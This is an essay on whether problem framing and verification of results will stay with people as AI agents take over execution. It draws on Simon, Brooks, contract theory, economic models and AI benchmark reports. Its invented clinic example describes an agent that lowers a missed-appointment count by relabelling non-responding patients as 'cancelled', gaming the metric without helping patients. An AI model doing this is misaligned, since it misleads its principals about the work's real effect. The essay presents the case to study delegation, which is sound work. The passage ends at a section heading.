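# Are framing a problem and verifying the result the hardest parts of work to delegate to AI?

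## What framing, execution and verification mean

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to make decisions while carrying it out. People delegate work to employees, contractors and professionals, and now also delegate some of it to AI agents. These are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides delegated work into three stages. A requester states what the agent should do, the agent acts on files, applications and records to do it, and the result is checked against the request.

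Many people expect AI to take over execution well before framing and verification, and some conclude that humans can stay in charge of goals by keeping those two steps for themselves. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the three terms mean, and a small invented example helps show why.

### A clinic with missed appointments

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent for a program that reduces missed appointments. The clinic books 100 patients a day, and on average 15 of them do not come. The request is incomplete because a missed appointment leaves a doctor idle and a patient untreated, and a program can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

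For example, the program might overbook by putting 115 patients into the 100 slots. If the same 15 percent stay away, about 98 people come and the doctors have very little idle time, but the number of patients who miss an appointment rises from 15 to about 17. That may satisfy a clinic that worries about idle doctors, but it doesn't help if the clinic is worried about diabetic patients who skip their check-ups.

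So somebody has to decide whether to count empty slots or untreated patients, whether the program may overbook, and whether it may read medical records to predict who won't show up. Problem framing means deciding what problem to solve, what counts as success and which constraints hold. The resulting written or formal statement is the specification, which may omit part of what the person meant. The clinic's one-sentence request is underspecified because it leaves out so much that several materially different programs would fit it.

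Execution is producing a result once the problem is framed. Here the agent reads the appointment records, fits a model that predicts absences, writes code to send reminders, connects it to the booking system and fixes what breaks.

The next step, verification, is finding out whether the result is correct and does what the clinic wanted. Suppose that after three months, recorded missed appointments have dropped from 15 a day to six. Attendance may have risen, or the program may be marking every patient who ignores a reminder as "cancelled", and nine of the 15 absent patients ignore their reminders. In that case, 85 patients still come in each day, as before. This could happen without anyone intending to cheat, since marking those patients as cancelled is a sensible way to free their slots.

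Verification gives the clinic evidence, but the clinic still has to decide whether to accept the program, which means using it, paying for it and answering for it. Xu and colleagues write that an agent is accountable for the result of delegated work. That may be a useful way to think about design, but a patient who loses an appointment will still complain to the clinic.

### Correct and fit for purpose

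The relabelled absences expose two questions inside verification. One is whether the program is correct, meaning that it meets the specification. The other is whether it is fit for what the clinic meant. The formal notation in Xu and colleagues helps to separate them. Let $T$ be the task as stated, including its constraints and its conditions for completion, and let $E_0$ be the state of the files and applications at the start. By time $t$ the agent has produced a record of actions $\tau_{0:t}$, a changed workspace $E_t$ and an outcome $O_t$. Verification is then a function of all of these:

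$$S_t = V(T, E_0, \tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the assessment. $V$ takes $T$ as given, so if $T$ amounts to "reduce the number of appointments with the status *missed*", the relabelling program passes without any error in $V$. Xu and colleagues list intended effects among the things to check, but a checker that works only from these inputs can use an intention only if $T$ includes it in some form. To catch the relabelling, the checker has to go back to the clinic, or know enough about clinics to suspect that the stated task was not the real one.

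A verifier is anything that checks the result, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another AI model or a person. A test suite can settle correctness with little effort where the specification is precise. Judging fitness usually requires a verifier with some access to the purpose behind the specification, so verification depends partly on framing. *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, an essay on creativity, states that the better defined a problem is, the more obvious the criteria for judging solutions become. If a clinic doesn't argue about empty slots and untreated patients before the program is written, it will have to do so when judging the finished program.

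### Framing and checking inside execution

Now suppose the clinic frames the problem well. It asks for a higher share of booked patients to attend, with no overbooking and no messages after eight in the evening. The agent still has to decide whether a patient who arrives 40 minutes late counts as attending, and whether the prediction model should be trained on last year's records, when the clinic was closed for a month. Each decision is a small act of framing, and a small check follows each, such as testing whether the model predicts absences in months it wasn't trained on.

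*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes the same structure in programming. It separates a "why loop", in which people turn an idea into working software and revise the idea, from a "how loop", which builds the software. Within the how loop, an outer loop delivers a feature, a middle loop delivers its smaller pieces, and an inner loop writes and tests code. The outer loops break work down for the inner ones and then validate the results.

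What counts as "execution" therefore depends on whose work is being described. A task that the clinic sees as pure execution involves a lot of framing and verification for the agent, and an agent that could do neither would not get far with any long task. Coding agents already do some of both. Xu and colleagues note that systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can, with suitable orchestration, work over several days, and that they have taken on parts of the assessment and revision that people used to do. The claim that framing and verification will stay with people can therefore apply only to the outermost layer, which is framing the overall task and verifying the final result.

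Even execution can change what a result means. Marking patients who didn't respond as cancelled was a detail of execution, several levels down, but it determined what the clinic's headline number meant.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers were arguing about framing long before AI agents existed. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a mechanizable process for applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, that this representation matches the real world where the problem touches it, and that all of this takes a practicable amount of computation. Very few problems have all six. Even chess falls short, because no practical program can compute the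 best move, so programs rely on approximate scores. Simon concluded that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few facts, such as the size of the family and a budget, but most requirements turn up during the work. When the architect reaches the heating system, he remembers or looks up the indoor temperature it must maintain and the coldest weather to expect. For a while the problem is well structured, though the design as a whole never is. Simon saw that a finished house can therefore meet every requirement that anyone thinks of at the final test and still violate one that the architect had satisfied earlier and then forgotten. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake if its first version respected patients' requests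 for no text messages but its rewrite dropped that rule.

Simon still thought machines could frame problems. He thought a solver with a large memory, and a mechanism for retrieving the relevant parts as it worked, could handle ill-structured problems without any new kind of process. He also rejected the idea that the "real" problem solving happens while structuring a problem. He and Allen Newell argued that if it did, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver would already have the structure for the rest. But he conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

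In the same year, the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber took a more pessimistic view in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called the problems of social policy "wicked". Such a problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it already points towards a particular kind of solution. It has no natural stopping point, its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no test of a solution is final, because the consequences keep spreading. The clinic's problem shares some of these features. If patients stay away because they cannot get time off work, the problem might lie with the clinic's opening hours or with local employers, and better reminders would not help. Simon thought the missing structure was mostly information that the solver had yet to retrieve, whereas Rittel and Webber thought some of it was a disagreement between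 people who want different things, which retrieving more information cannot settle.

Psychologists studied framing as part of their research on creativity. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems, where the problem, the method and the standard for a good solution are all known, from discovered problems, where the solver has to find all three. In a 1971 experiment, reprinted in Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), they watched 31 male art-school students each compose a still life from a table of 27 objects and draw it with no time limit. They scored what each student did before drawing: how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were and how closely he explored the objects. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings. The three measures combined correlated 0.54 with ratings of originality, but only 0.28 with ratings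 of craftsmanship, which was not statistically significant.

The study was small, and the researchers warned against concluding that handling more objects causes originality. Sawyer adds in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that they traced 27 of the students five years after graduation, and that eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art. The judges agreed only weakly about originality (a coefficient of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even experts may not share a standard for verifying the answer when the solver has to discover the problem.

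In a 1988 reply, Csikszentmihalyi used the distinction against Simon, who had pointed to a program called BACON that rediscovered scientific laws from data. Csikszentmihalyi objected that the programmers had given BACON data they already knew to contain regularities, along with the means of describing them. He argued that a bright high school student with the same help could repeat the discoveries, and nobody would call the student creative for it. The objection is still useful when an AI system solves an impressive problem, because it is a reason to check who chose the problem and who decided what would count as solving it. Csikszentmihalyi thought programs might one day match human creativity if their designers built in things like motivation and the ability to choose problems.

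### Principals and agents

Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts for it the agent, which can be an employee, a lawyer or software. In the example, the clinic is the principal. An agent usually knows more than the principal about what it did and why, and it may pursue something other than what the principal wants. The principal can watch the agent closely, which takes time, or reward it for a measured result, which encourages it to pursue the measure instead of the principal's goal. An AI agent draws no salary and need not be lazy or greedy, but the gap in knowledge remains. It may have made hundreds of choices that the clinic never saw, and if its training or instructions reward a lower count of missed appointments, it can lower the count without helping patients.

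### Four meanings of "hard to delegate"

People who call framing or verification hard to delegate may mean that AI does it worse than a person would. Suppose the agent has to choose a measure for the clinic. It picks empty slots because the booking system records them, while an experienced receptionist would have asked about the patients. That claim is about particular systems, so it might not hold for a better model.

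They may instead mean that handing the part over takes nearly as much work as doing it. Suppose the manager spends an afternoon explaining which patients matter most, why one doctor refuses double bookings and what went wrong with the last reminder system. By evening the manager has done most of the framing. Morris suspects that reports on AI and programmers' productivity are mixed for a similar reason, since people may spend more time specifying and reviewing code than the AI saves them. A more capable agent reduces this work only if it can find out for itself what the manager would have had to explain.

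A different worry is that framing failures are hard to notice. Code that crashes gets attention, but a monthly report can look fine even when its measure was badly chosen. An agent that frames problems well 95 times in 100 could still be difficult to rely on if nobody can tell which five went wrong.

And some people mean that there are reasons to keep the part even if AI does it well, and high benchmark scores don't refute those reasons. A clinic that chooses between the doctors' time and the patients' care is choosing whom it serves, and it may think that its own staff should make and defend that choice. Morris expects people to run the why loop because "we're the ones who want what it produces".

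Much of the disagreement about delegation comes from mixing these meanings. A doctor might say that an AI cannot decide what the clinic should aim for, meaning that it should not be the one to decide. An engineer might reply with test results showing that a model wrote better problem statements than people did. Both may be right, because whether an AI should choose the clinic's aims is a separate question from how well it writes problem statements.

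There are four views about who will, or should, frame delegated work and verify the result. The first is that people will keep doing both because these are the hard parts. This view has a long history in software, where Fred Brooks argued in 1986 that the difficulty lies in deciding what to build. The second is that AI will take over both, as it is taking over execution. The third is that the two differ, and verification is the easy part because confirming a good answer generally takes less work than finding one. The fourth is that people should keep both however well AI could do them, because whoever sets the goals and accepts the results is in charge.

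## The case that both parts will stay with people

The best-known statement of the belief that people will keep both framing and verification comes from software engineering. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of programming into essence and accident. The essence is working out a program's concepts, such as what data it holds, how the items relate and what should happen in each case. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing those concepts in a form a computer can run. He believed that the hard part was the "specification, design, and testing" of the concepts, and that better tools mostly removed accidents.

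Brooks's two categories don't exactly match framing, execution and verification. He counted design as essential, whereas a clinic that orders a whole program would see most of the design as execution. He also divided testing between the categories, treating tests of whether the concepts are right as essential and tests of whether the code represents them faithfully as accidental. That is close to the difference between checking that a program is fit for its purpose and checking that it is correct.

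### The limit on what better tools can save

Brooks's argument about tools rests on simple arithmetic. The time a project takes is the sum of the times its parts take, so a tool that speeds up one part can't save more than that part's time. If a tool removes a share $e$ of the work completely, then

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{1-e}$$

A tenfold gain therefore requires $e$ to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that accidents still took up that much of a programmer's time. Earlier tools had already removed the largest ones. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain, because programmers no longer had to think about registers and memory addresses.

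Suppose the clinic's program for reducing missed appointments takes ten hours by hand: one to frame, seven to execute and two to check. An agent that executes instantly cuts this to three hours, so faster execution can make the work at most 3.3 times as fast. Checking grows from a fifth of the work to two-thirds, although it is no harder than before.

Brooks gave several reasons why the essential part would stay hard. One is that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary. A physicist can hope to find a simple law behind complicated phenomena, but a program has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. Somebody has to find out that one of the clinic's doctors refuses double bookings, because no general principle predicts it.

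He expected little help from AI: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." Programs could already be generated from a statement of the problem in narrow fields such as sorting, but he found it hard to imagine how this could work for ordinary software. Coding agents now do it routinely, so he was too pessimistic on this point.

A project at OpenAI is a rough test of the nine-tenths condition. Over five months, a team there built a software product in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have. If that holds for the whole project, then either accidents made up nine-tenths of the work or Codex took over some of the essence, and either would be a problem for Brooks's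 argument. But the team made the estimate itself and had no hand-built version to compare with. The estimate may also leave out the hours people spent deciding what the product should do. Lopopolo writes, "Humans steer. Agents execute", which is roughly the division Brooks would have predicted.

### Why no specification is complete

Brooks also thought clients don't know what they want. He argued that, even with engineers' help, they can't specify a modern program completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it. For example, the clinic's manager might see a draft reminder that begins "You have missed three appointments this year" and realise she doesn't want to scold patients. An interview beforehand might not have revealed this, because she may have had no opinion until she saw the message.

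Economists and lawyers have found the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. In practice nobody can write one, because the parties can't foresee everything, and working out and drafting every clause costs more than it is worth. Some terms would also be useless because no court could tell whether the agent had kept them. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

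Sometimes it is better to leave gaps in a contract even when the parties could fill them. If they expect to learn more later, they can sign a partial agreement now and renegotiate. A clinic does something similar when it asks for a first version, looks at it and revises the request. If that is the sensible approach, the clinic has to stay involved after delegating the task, because it does some of the framing while examining the results.

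Adding more to the specification can also make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered whether schools should pay teachers according to test scores. Creative problem-solving is harder to measure than test scores, so teachers paid by scores would spend less time on it and more on test preparation. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a clinic can count missed appointments far more easily than it can measure whether patients trust it. If it judges the program strictly by the count, it may lose some of that trust. Somebody therefore has to judge the result as a whole, and the people who run the clinic seem well placed to do it.

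These are good reasons to expect gaps in any specification, but weaker reasons to expect that only the principal can fill them. People delegate to one another under incomplete contracts all the time, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example to explain how. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A person hired on the same terms walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows she might have to pay for the breakage or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about it. Law and custom supply the terms missing from her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the same outside norms, and they treat this as a research problem that people could solve.

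So the clinic would give even a human programmer an incomplete specification. The contracts argument therefore favours people only if agents fill the gaps less well than the programmer would.

Contract theory doesn't always give the principal the final say over gaps in a contract either. Someone needs the authority to decide what the contract doesn't cover, and the standard result is that it should go to the party whose decisions in those cases matter more for the joint outcome. Sometimes that party is the agent, and the best arrangement is to sell the agent the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system is to reward it for the wider results of the enterprise as well as for its own narrow task.

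### What people keep in practice

Some teams that use agents heavily have written down which jobs they will not delegate. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) describes a library of 265 rules for translating one hard computational problem into another, so that a solver for the second can also solve the first. Agents wrote and reviewed the code without supervision. People chose which rules to add, verified the algorithms, wrote the standard examples and approved each addition to the main code.

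Pan and colleagues say that all four jobs must remain with people, but their reasons differ. People choose the rules because they know what users need. A person authorises additions because a mistake could compromise security and someone has to be responsible for it. People verify the algorithms because Pan and colleagues think language models reason poorly about hard problems, citing the models' record in research-level mathematics. This last reason is a claim about particular models, and newer models have weakened it.

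In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used an agent to look for a better consensus protocol, a set of rules that keeps copies of a database in agreement when machines or networks fail. In about 24 hours, and for about $200, the agent designed a new protocol, built it, tested it and proved with a proof checker that the design was safe. The same system found four unreported flaws in existing protocols.

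Burgelin and colleagues still maintain that human experts are essential before, during and after such a search. They had organised the known techniques into a library for the agent and set the definition of safety that its proofs had to meet. When they gave a general-purpose agent an existing codebase and 20 rounds of experiments, it found only marginal improvements, though the comparison wasn't fair because the codebase lacked two of the protocols that the successful design built on. The proof showed that the copies would never disagree, but not that every request would eventually get an answer. Brooks had warned in 1986 that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification.

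### Cheap execution and expensive checking

The most ambitious argument for human verification comes from economics. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task $i$, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K\,(A + P)} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w(S)\;t_i}{S}$$

The first is the cost of automating the task, which rises with $H_i$, a measure of the task's complexity, and falls as computing power $K$ and the stocks of public knowledge $A$ and private knowledge $P$ grow. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result. Here $t_i$ is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, $S$ is the checker's accumulated experience, and $w(S)$ is the price of the checker's time.

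The cost of automation keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but feedback doesn't speed up in the same way. If the clinic's program crashes, everyone knows within seconds, whereas it may take three months to learn whether attendance has risen. Although the manager doesn't spend those three months checking, Catalini and colleagues count them as a cost because whoever approved the program has to answer for it throughout.

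Experience is scarce too, and automation may make it scarcer, because people learn to check work partly by doing it. In the simplest version of the model, practice adds to experience, and a constant fraction of experience fades each year. If agents take over half of the practice and no training replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves, and at constant wages each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with automation reducing practice, although the fall could have other causes.

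Experience makes each check cheaper if it raises a checker's speed more than her pay, and more expensive if it raises her pay more. Catalini and colleagues describe checking as becoming expensive in one part of their paper because experience disappears, and in another because experienced checkers are paid so much. They take wages as given, so their model can't show which effect is larger.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and it verifies the result when the check fits its budget. This gives four zones, shown here with examples from the clinic:

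| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: sending reminders on time | Runaway risk zone: predicting which patients can safely wait a year |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: calming a frightened patient | Pure tacit zone: deciding whether to open a second clinic |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. The dangerous ones are at the top right, where work is cheap to automate but hard to check. For example, if an agent makes plausible predictions about which patients can wait, the clinic saves money at once, but the mistakes appear a year later. Firms that hold back from automating such tasks lose ground to competitors.

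Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay experts well to verify work where somebody is liable for failures, but they expect a lot of other work to go unchecked. That makes theirs a slightly odd argument for the view that people will keep verification.

### When skipping the check makes sense

The clinic's program shows how this can happen without any carelessness. Suppose 30 percent of the agent's results are defective, and the two-hour check catches 80 percent of the defects. The clinic then catches a defect in 24 percent of cases, and each one costs nine hours: seven to redo the work by hand and two to check it again. In another 6 percent of cases the defect gets through and costs $L$ hours. The expected costs in hours are

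$$\text{with the check:}\quad 3 + 0.24 \times 9 + 0.06L = 5.16 + 0.06L$$

$$\text{without it:}\quad 1 + 0.3L$$

Checking saves time only when $L$, the time lost to a missed defect, is more than about 17 hours. If $L$ is lower, the clinic should use the program without checking it.

The threshold is the sum of the time the clinic spends finding a defect and the time it spends fixing it. At two hours per check and 0.24 defects caught per check, finding each defect takes about 8.3 hours, and fixing it takes nine more. The calculation assumes that the redone work is correct, that checks never raise false alarms, that all defects are equally easy to catch and that the clinic can estimate the loss in hours. If the agent could fix its own defects without taking any of the clinic's time, the clinic would need only two hours to check each repair, and the threshold would fall to about 10 hours.

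The clinic could also do all the work by hand. If ten hours of careful human work leaves no defects, this becomes the best choice once a missed defect would lose the clinic more than about 81 hours. So the clinic should use the agent without checking when little is at stake, check the agent's work when the stakes are moderate, and do the work by hand when they are very high.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general result of this kind. A rational worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking, depending on how efficiently she does the task herself and how good she is at finding errors. Mixing these options is never strictly better, because in the model her payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch a worker from careful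 manual work to delegation with no checks.

Huang and colleagues used records of one doctor diagnosing patients from chest X-rays to show how real data could fit the model. The doctor got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone, the AI got 14, and the doctor with the AI's help got 15 while spending about a third less time. Interpreted through the model, these results mean the doctor spent most of that time checking and caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The estimate depends on a difference of one case, so it says very little about doctors in general. But if the clinic's check caught only 9 percent of defects, checking would never be its best choice. The clinic would skip the check when a missed defect meant losing less than 30 hours, and do the work by hand when it meant losing more.

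Better agents weaken the case for checking as well. If the defect rate falls from 30 percent to 5 percent, the clinic has to check many more good programs to find each bad one, and the threshold rises from 17 hours to 59. The clinic might then stop checking, even though no AI has learned to do it.

So far the clinic has borne the whole loss. Now suppose a missed defect wastes 40 hours, ten for staff and 30 for patients who travel to appointments that no longer exist. If the clinic counts only its own hours, it expects to spend 4.0 if it skips the check and 5.8 if it checks, so it skips. With patients' hours included, the expected total is 13 hours if it skips and 7.6 if it checks. Skipping saves the clinic less than two hours but takes about seven more from its patients. Writing the program by hand would have taken less time in total than skipping the check.

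The same thing can happen inside an organisation, because an employee who approves bad work may bear only a small part of the damage. *No Silver Bullet* didn't need to address this problem, but managers of coding agents do. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who skims an agent's code is judging that a closer reading isn't worth the effort, and the supply of reviewers doesn't grow just because agents produce more code.

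Catalini and colleagues generalize this point by adding a term for liability. A firm weighs the cost of verification against the share of the damage it will have to pay for, so its spending on verification shrinks towards zero as that share does. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, among other measures. In the example, a clinic that had to compensate its patients would check, because it would face the full 40 hours, which is well above the threshold.

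### What a bottleneck can and can't show

A serious objection to much of this is that the slowest part of the work today could still be automated later. In the clinic's case, checking takes up two-thirds of the remaining work only because the agent cut execution time to zero, so automating checking would now save the most time. An agent that halved the checking time would raise the speed-up from 3.3 to 5, and one that checked reliably with no human help would raise it to 10. Brooks's own history includes a similar case, in which programmers waited so long for the computer to return their results that they forgot what they had been thinking, until time-sharing removed most of the wait.

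Brooks showed that conceptual work is slow and difficult for people, but not that it requires a person. His doubts about AI were mostly about the rule-based systems of the 1980s.

Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They count a check as human verification only while nobody can measure what it looks for. When a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer's judgement, they reclassify it as execution. This makes it almost true by definition that people will keep verification, but leaves open how much of it will remain. They describe the area that needs flexible human expertise as a "retreating" frontier. They note that experts help push it back, because every code review and correction becomes a record that an agent can learn from.

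Their case for a lasting human role therefore depends heavily on AI being bad at checking AI. When they allow AI checkers into the model, the cost of verification falls as computing power grows, as the cost of automation does. They then add a penalty, because a checker that resembles the agent may share its blind spots. They assume this penalty is large but don't estimate it. If it were small, verification would become cheap along with automation.

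The objection is weaker against the argument from unformed wants. A more capable agent might guess that the clinic's manager would dislike a scolding reminder, but if she has no opinion yet, the agent has nothing to look up. Even then, she might not have to do much of the framing. In the project that Pan and colleagues describe, an agent interviews an expert one question at a time, checks that the proposed rule isn't already in the library and drafts the formal proposal. The expert only has to answer in ordinary mathematical language. If the clinic's agent asked the manager a few good questions and showed her two sample reminders, her hour of framing might shrink to 15 minutes. She would still decide what she wanted, but the agent would do most of the work of turning her answers into a problem it could solve.

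## The case that AI will take over both parts

If an agent cuts the time the manager spends framing a problem from an hour to 15 minutes, it has already taken over most of that work. People who expect AI to take over both framing and verification think the remaining 15 minutes will shrink too, along with the time she spends checking the result.

People who expect AI to take over both parts regard framing and judging as skills that people improve through practice and feedback, which a model can learn from too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supports this view by describing how the company's staff progress. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button. With more experience, the same person might have to design an investigation into why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. If people learn to frame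 problems by working their way up to it, a model might be able to do the same.

Anthropic places its model, Claude, in the middle of this progression. People still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

### The argument from past automation

Anthropic suggests that research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, "might be just another AI capability" that systems lack for a while and then acquire. Its precedents are explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. The board game Go is an older precedent. Strong players judged positions partly by an intuition they couldn't turn into rules, yet in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AI has also learned to write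 ordinary software from a description, which Brooks doubted it could do.

These cases show that machines can learn a skill even when nobody can write down its rules. They are less useful for forecasting, because the list leaves out every skill that machines still lack and so can't show how often predictions that machines will learn a skill come true. The machines also had plenty to learn from. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, and each ended in a clear win or loss. Decisions about what to work on leave much thinner records. When a clinic decides against overbooking, the minutes may give the decision one line, and nobody finds out what overbooking would have done.

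*Four views of AI automation*, an essay about AI companies, describes two ways for models to take over more of a company's decisions. Imitation learning trains a model to copy what the staff already do, which requires records of good decisions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so it can teach the model to do things no employee has done, but it requires a way to measure success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choices such as a new research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm.

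People may also be unable to escape automation by moving into framing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. AI has more general skills, and the paper argues that a system able to do all of today's remote work could probably learn new jobs as they appeared. Framing could be one of those jobs.

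### How agents take over the framing

An agent can take over much of the framing without choosing its own goals. It can, for example, interview the user, as the agent in Pan and colleagues' project does. Claude Code has a tool for this that asks multiple-choice questions. Choosing the questions is part of framing, because the clinic's agent has to work out which missing information would change the program.

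The agent can use the manager's answers to draft a specification and a set of acceptance tests, which are checks that the finished program must pass. One test might simulate a patient who ignores every reminder, and fail the program if it marks that patient as "cancelled". The manager then has a page to review rather than write. However, it is easier to correct something on the page than to notice that something is missing, so if the agent has misunderstood her, the same mistake may end up in both the specification and the tests.

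An agent can also predict what she wants from her past decisions. Suppose she has compared many pairs of draft reminders. A common method gives each draft a score $r$ and adjusts the scores until they fit her choices, using

$$P(\text{she prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a polite draft scores two points more than a scolding one, the formula predicts that she will choose it 88 percent of the time. A model that has learned to compute the scores from the text can also score drafts she hasn't seen, so the agent can throw out the scolding ones before they reach her. This works best for decisions that resemble earlier ones, and her choices between reminders contain very little information about whether she should open a second clinic.

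Finally, an agent can produce many candidates and let her choose. If each draft is acceptable with probability $p$, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ drafts is acceptable is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Someone who doesn't know what she wants until she sees it can choose from several AI drafts. If each draft independently has a 20 percent chance of being good, ten drafts give her an 89 percent chance of finding a good one. This weakens a strong reason for expecting people to keep the job of framing problems, which was that they can't always say what they want in advance.

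But drafts from one model are rarely independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands the request half the time, making all its drafts unacceptable, and otherwise each draft has a 40 percent chance of being acceptable. The average chance per draft is still 20 percent, but the chance that ten drafts include an acceptable one drops to about 50 percent, and making more drafts barely raises it.

These methods reinforce one another. Each choice the manager makes improves the agent's predictions, which leaves her with fewer choices to make. Companies also have a strong incentive to keep automating, because the parts of the work that people still do become bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, and that human code review has begun to delay work. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind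 past incidents on its website.

### What the trend figures measure

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are perhaps the most striking evidence of progress. The index consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives a brief and any files it needs. It succeeds if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

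This is a large improvement in execution over 13 months, but the index leaves agents little of the framing to do. Most of the briefs came from jobs that clients had paid for. The freelancers who had done those jobs supplied the briefs, and the researchers cleaned them up and asked for anything missing. In the original tests, the researchers prompted agents not to ask questions. They also excluded work that required talking to clients or whose results took time to appear. The clinic's program would have been excluded on both grounds, since the agent would need to talk to the manager and then wait three months to see whether attendance rose.

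People also did the verification. Three evaluators voted on each result after comparing it with the professional's version, which the clinic's manager wouldn't have. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rubrics, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluations took only 11 minutes on average, partly because the agents' mistakes were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer as the work improved.

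One finding supports the view that AI will take over verification. Many early failures happened because agents couldn't check and fix their own work, especially in visual projects. An agent that now succeeds on two-fifths of the projects has probably become better at checking its work as it goes, even though people still make the final judgement.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI is doing, along with the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The 26 percent would be too high if those ratings were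 too generous, although the trend could still be real if they were equally generous in both months. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that Claude was choosing the goals, because a person could still set the goal of a project that Claude led and later accept the result.

Claude's share could also rise without people handing anything over. Suppose people led the same 100 projects in February and August, and in August Claude also led 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Its share would rise from zero to 26 percent. Something like this happens at Anthropic to some extent. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

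Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how fast the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores are growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times if the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the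 evidence that METR found most informative.

Benchmark tasks are well-specified in the sense that someone has already chosen the problem and written the answer key or the test. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to more complex work. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks without getting better at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

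### Does progress on briefed work carry over?

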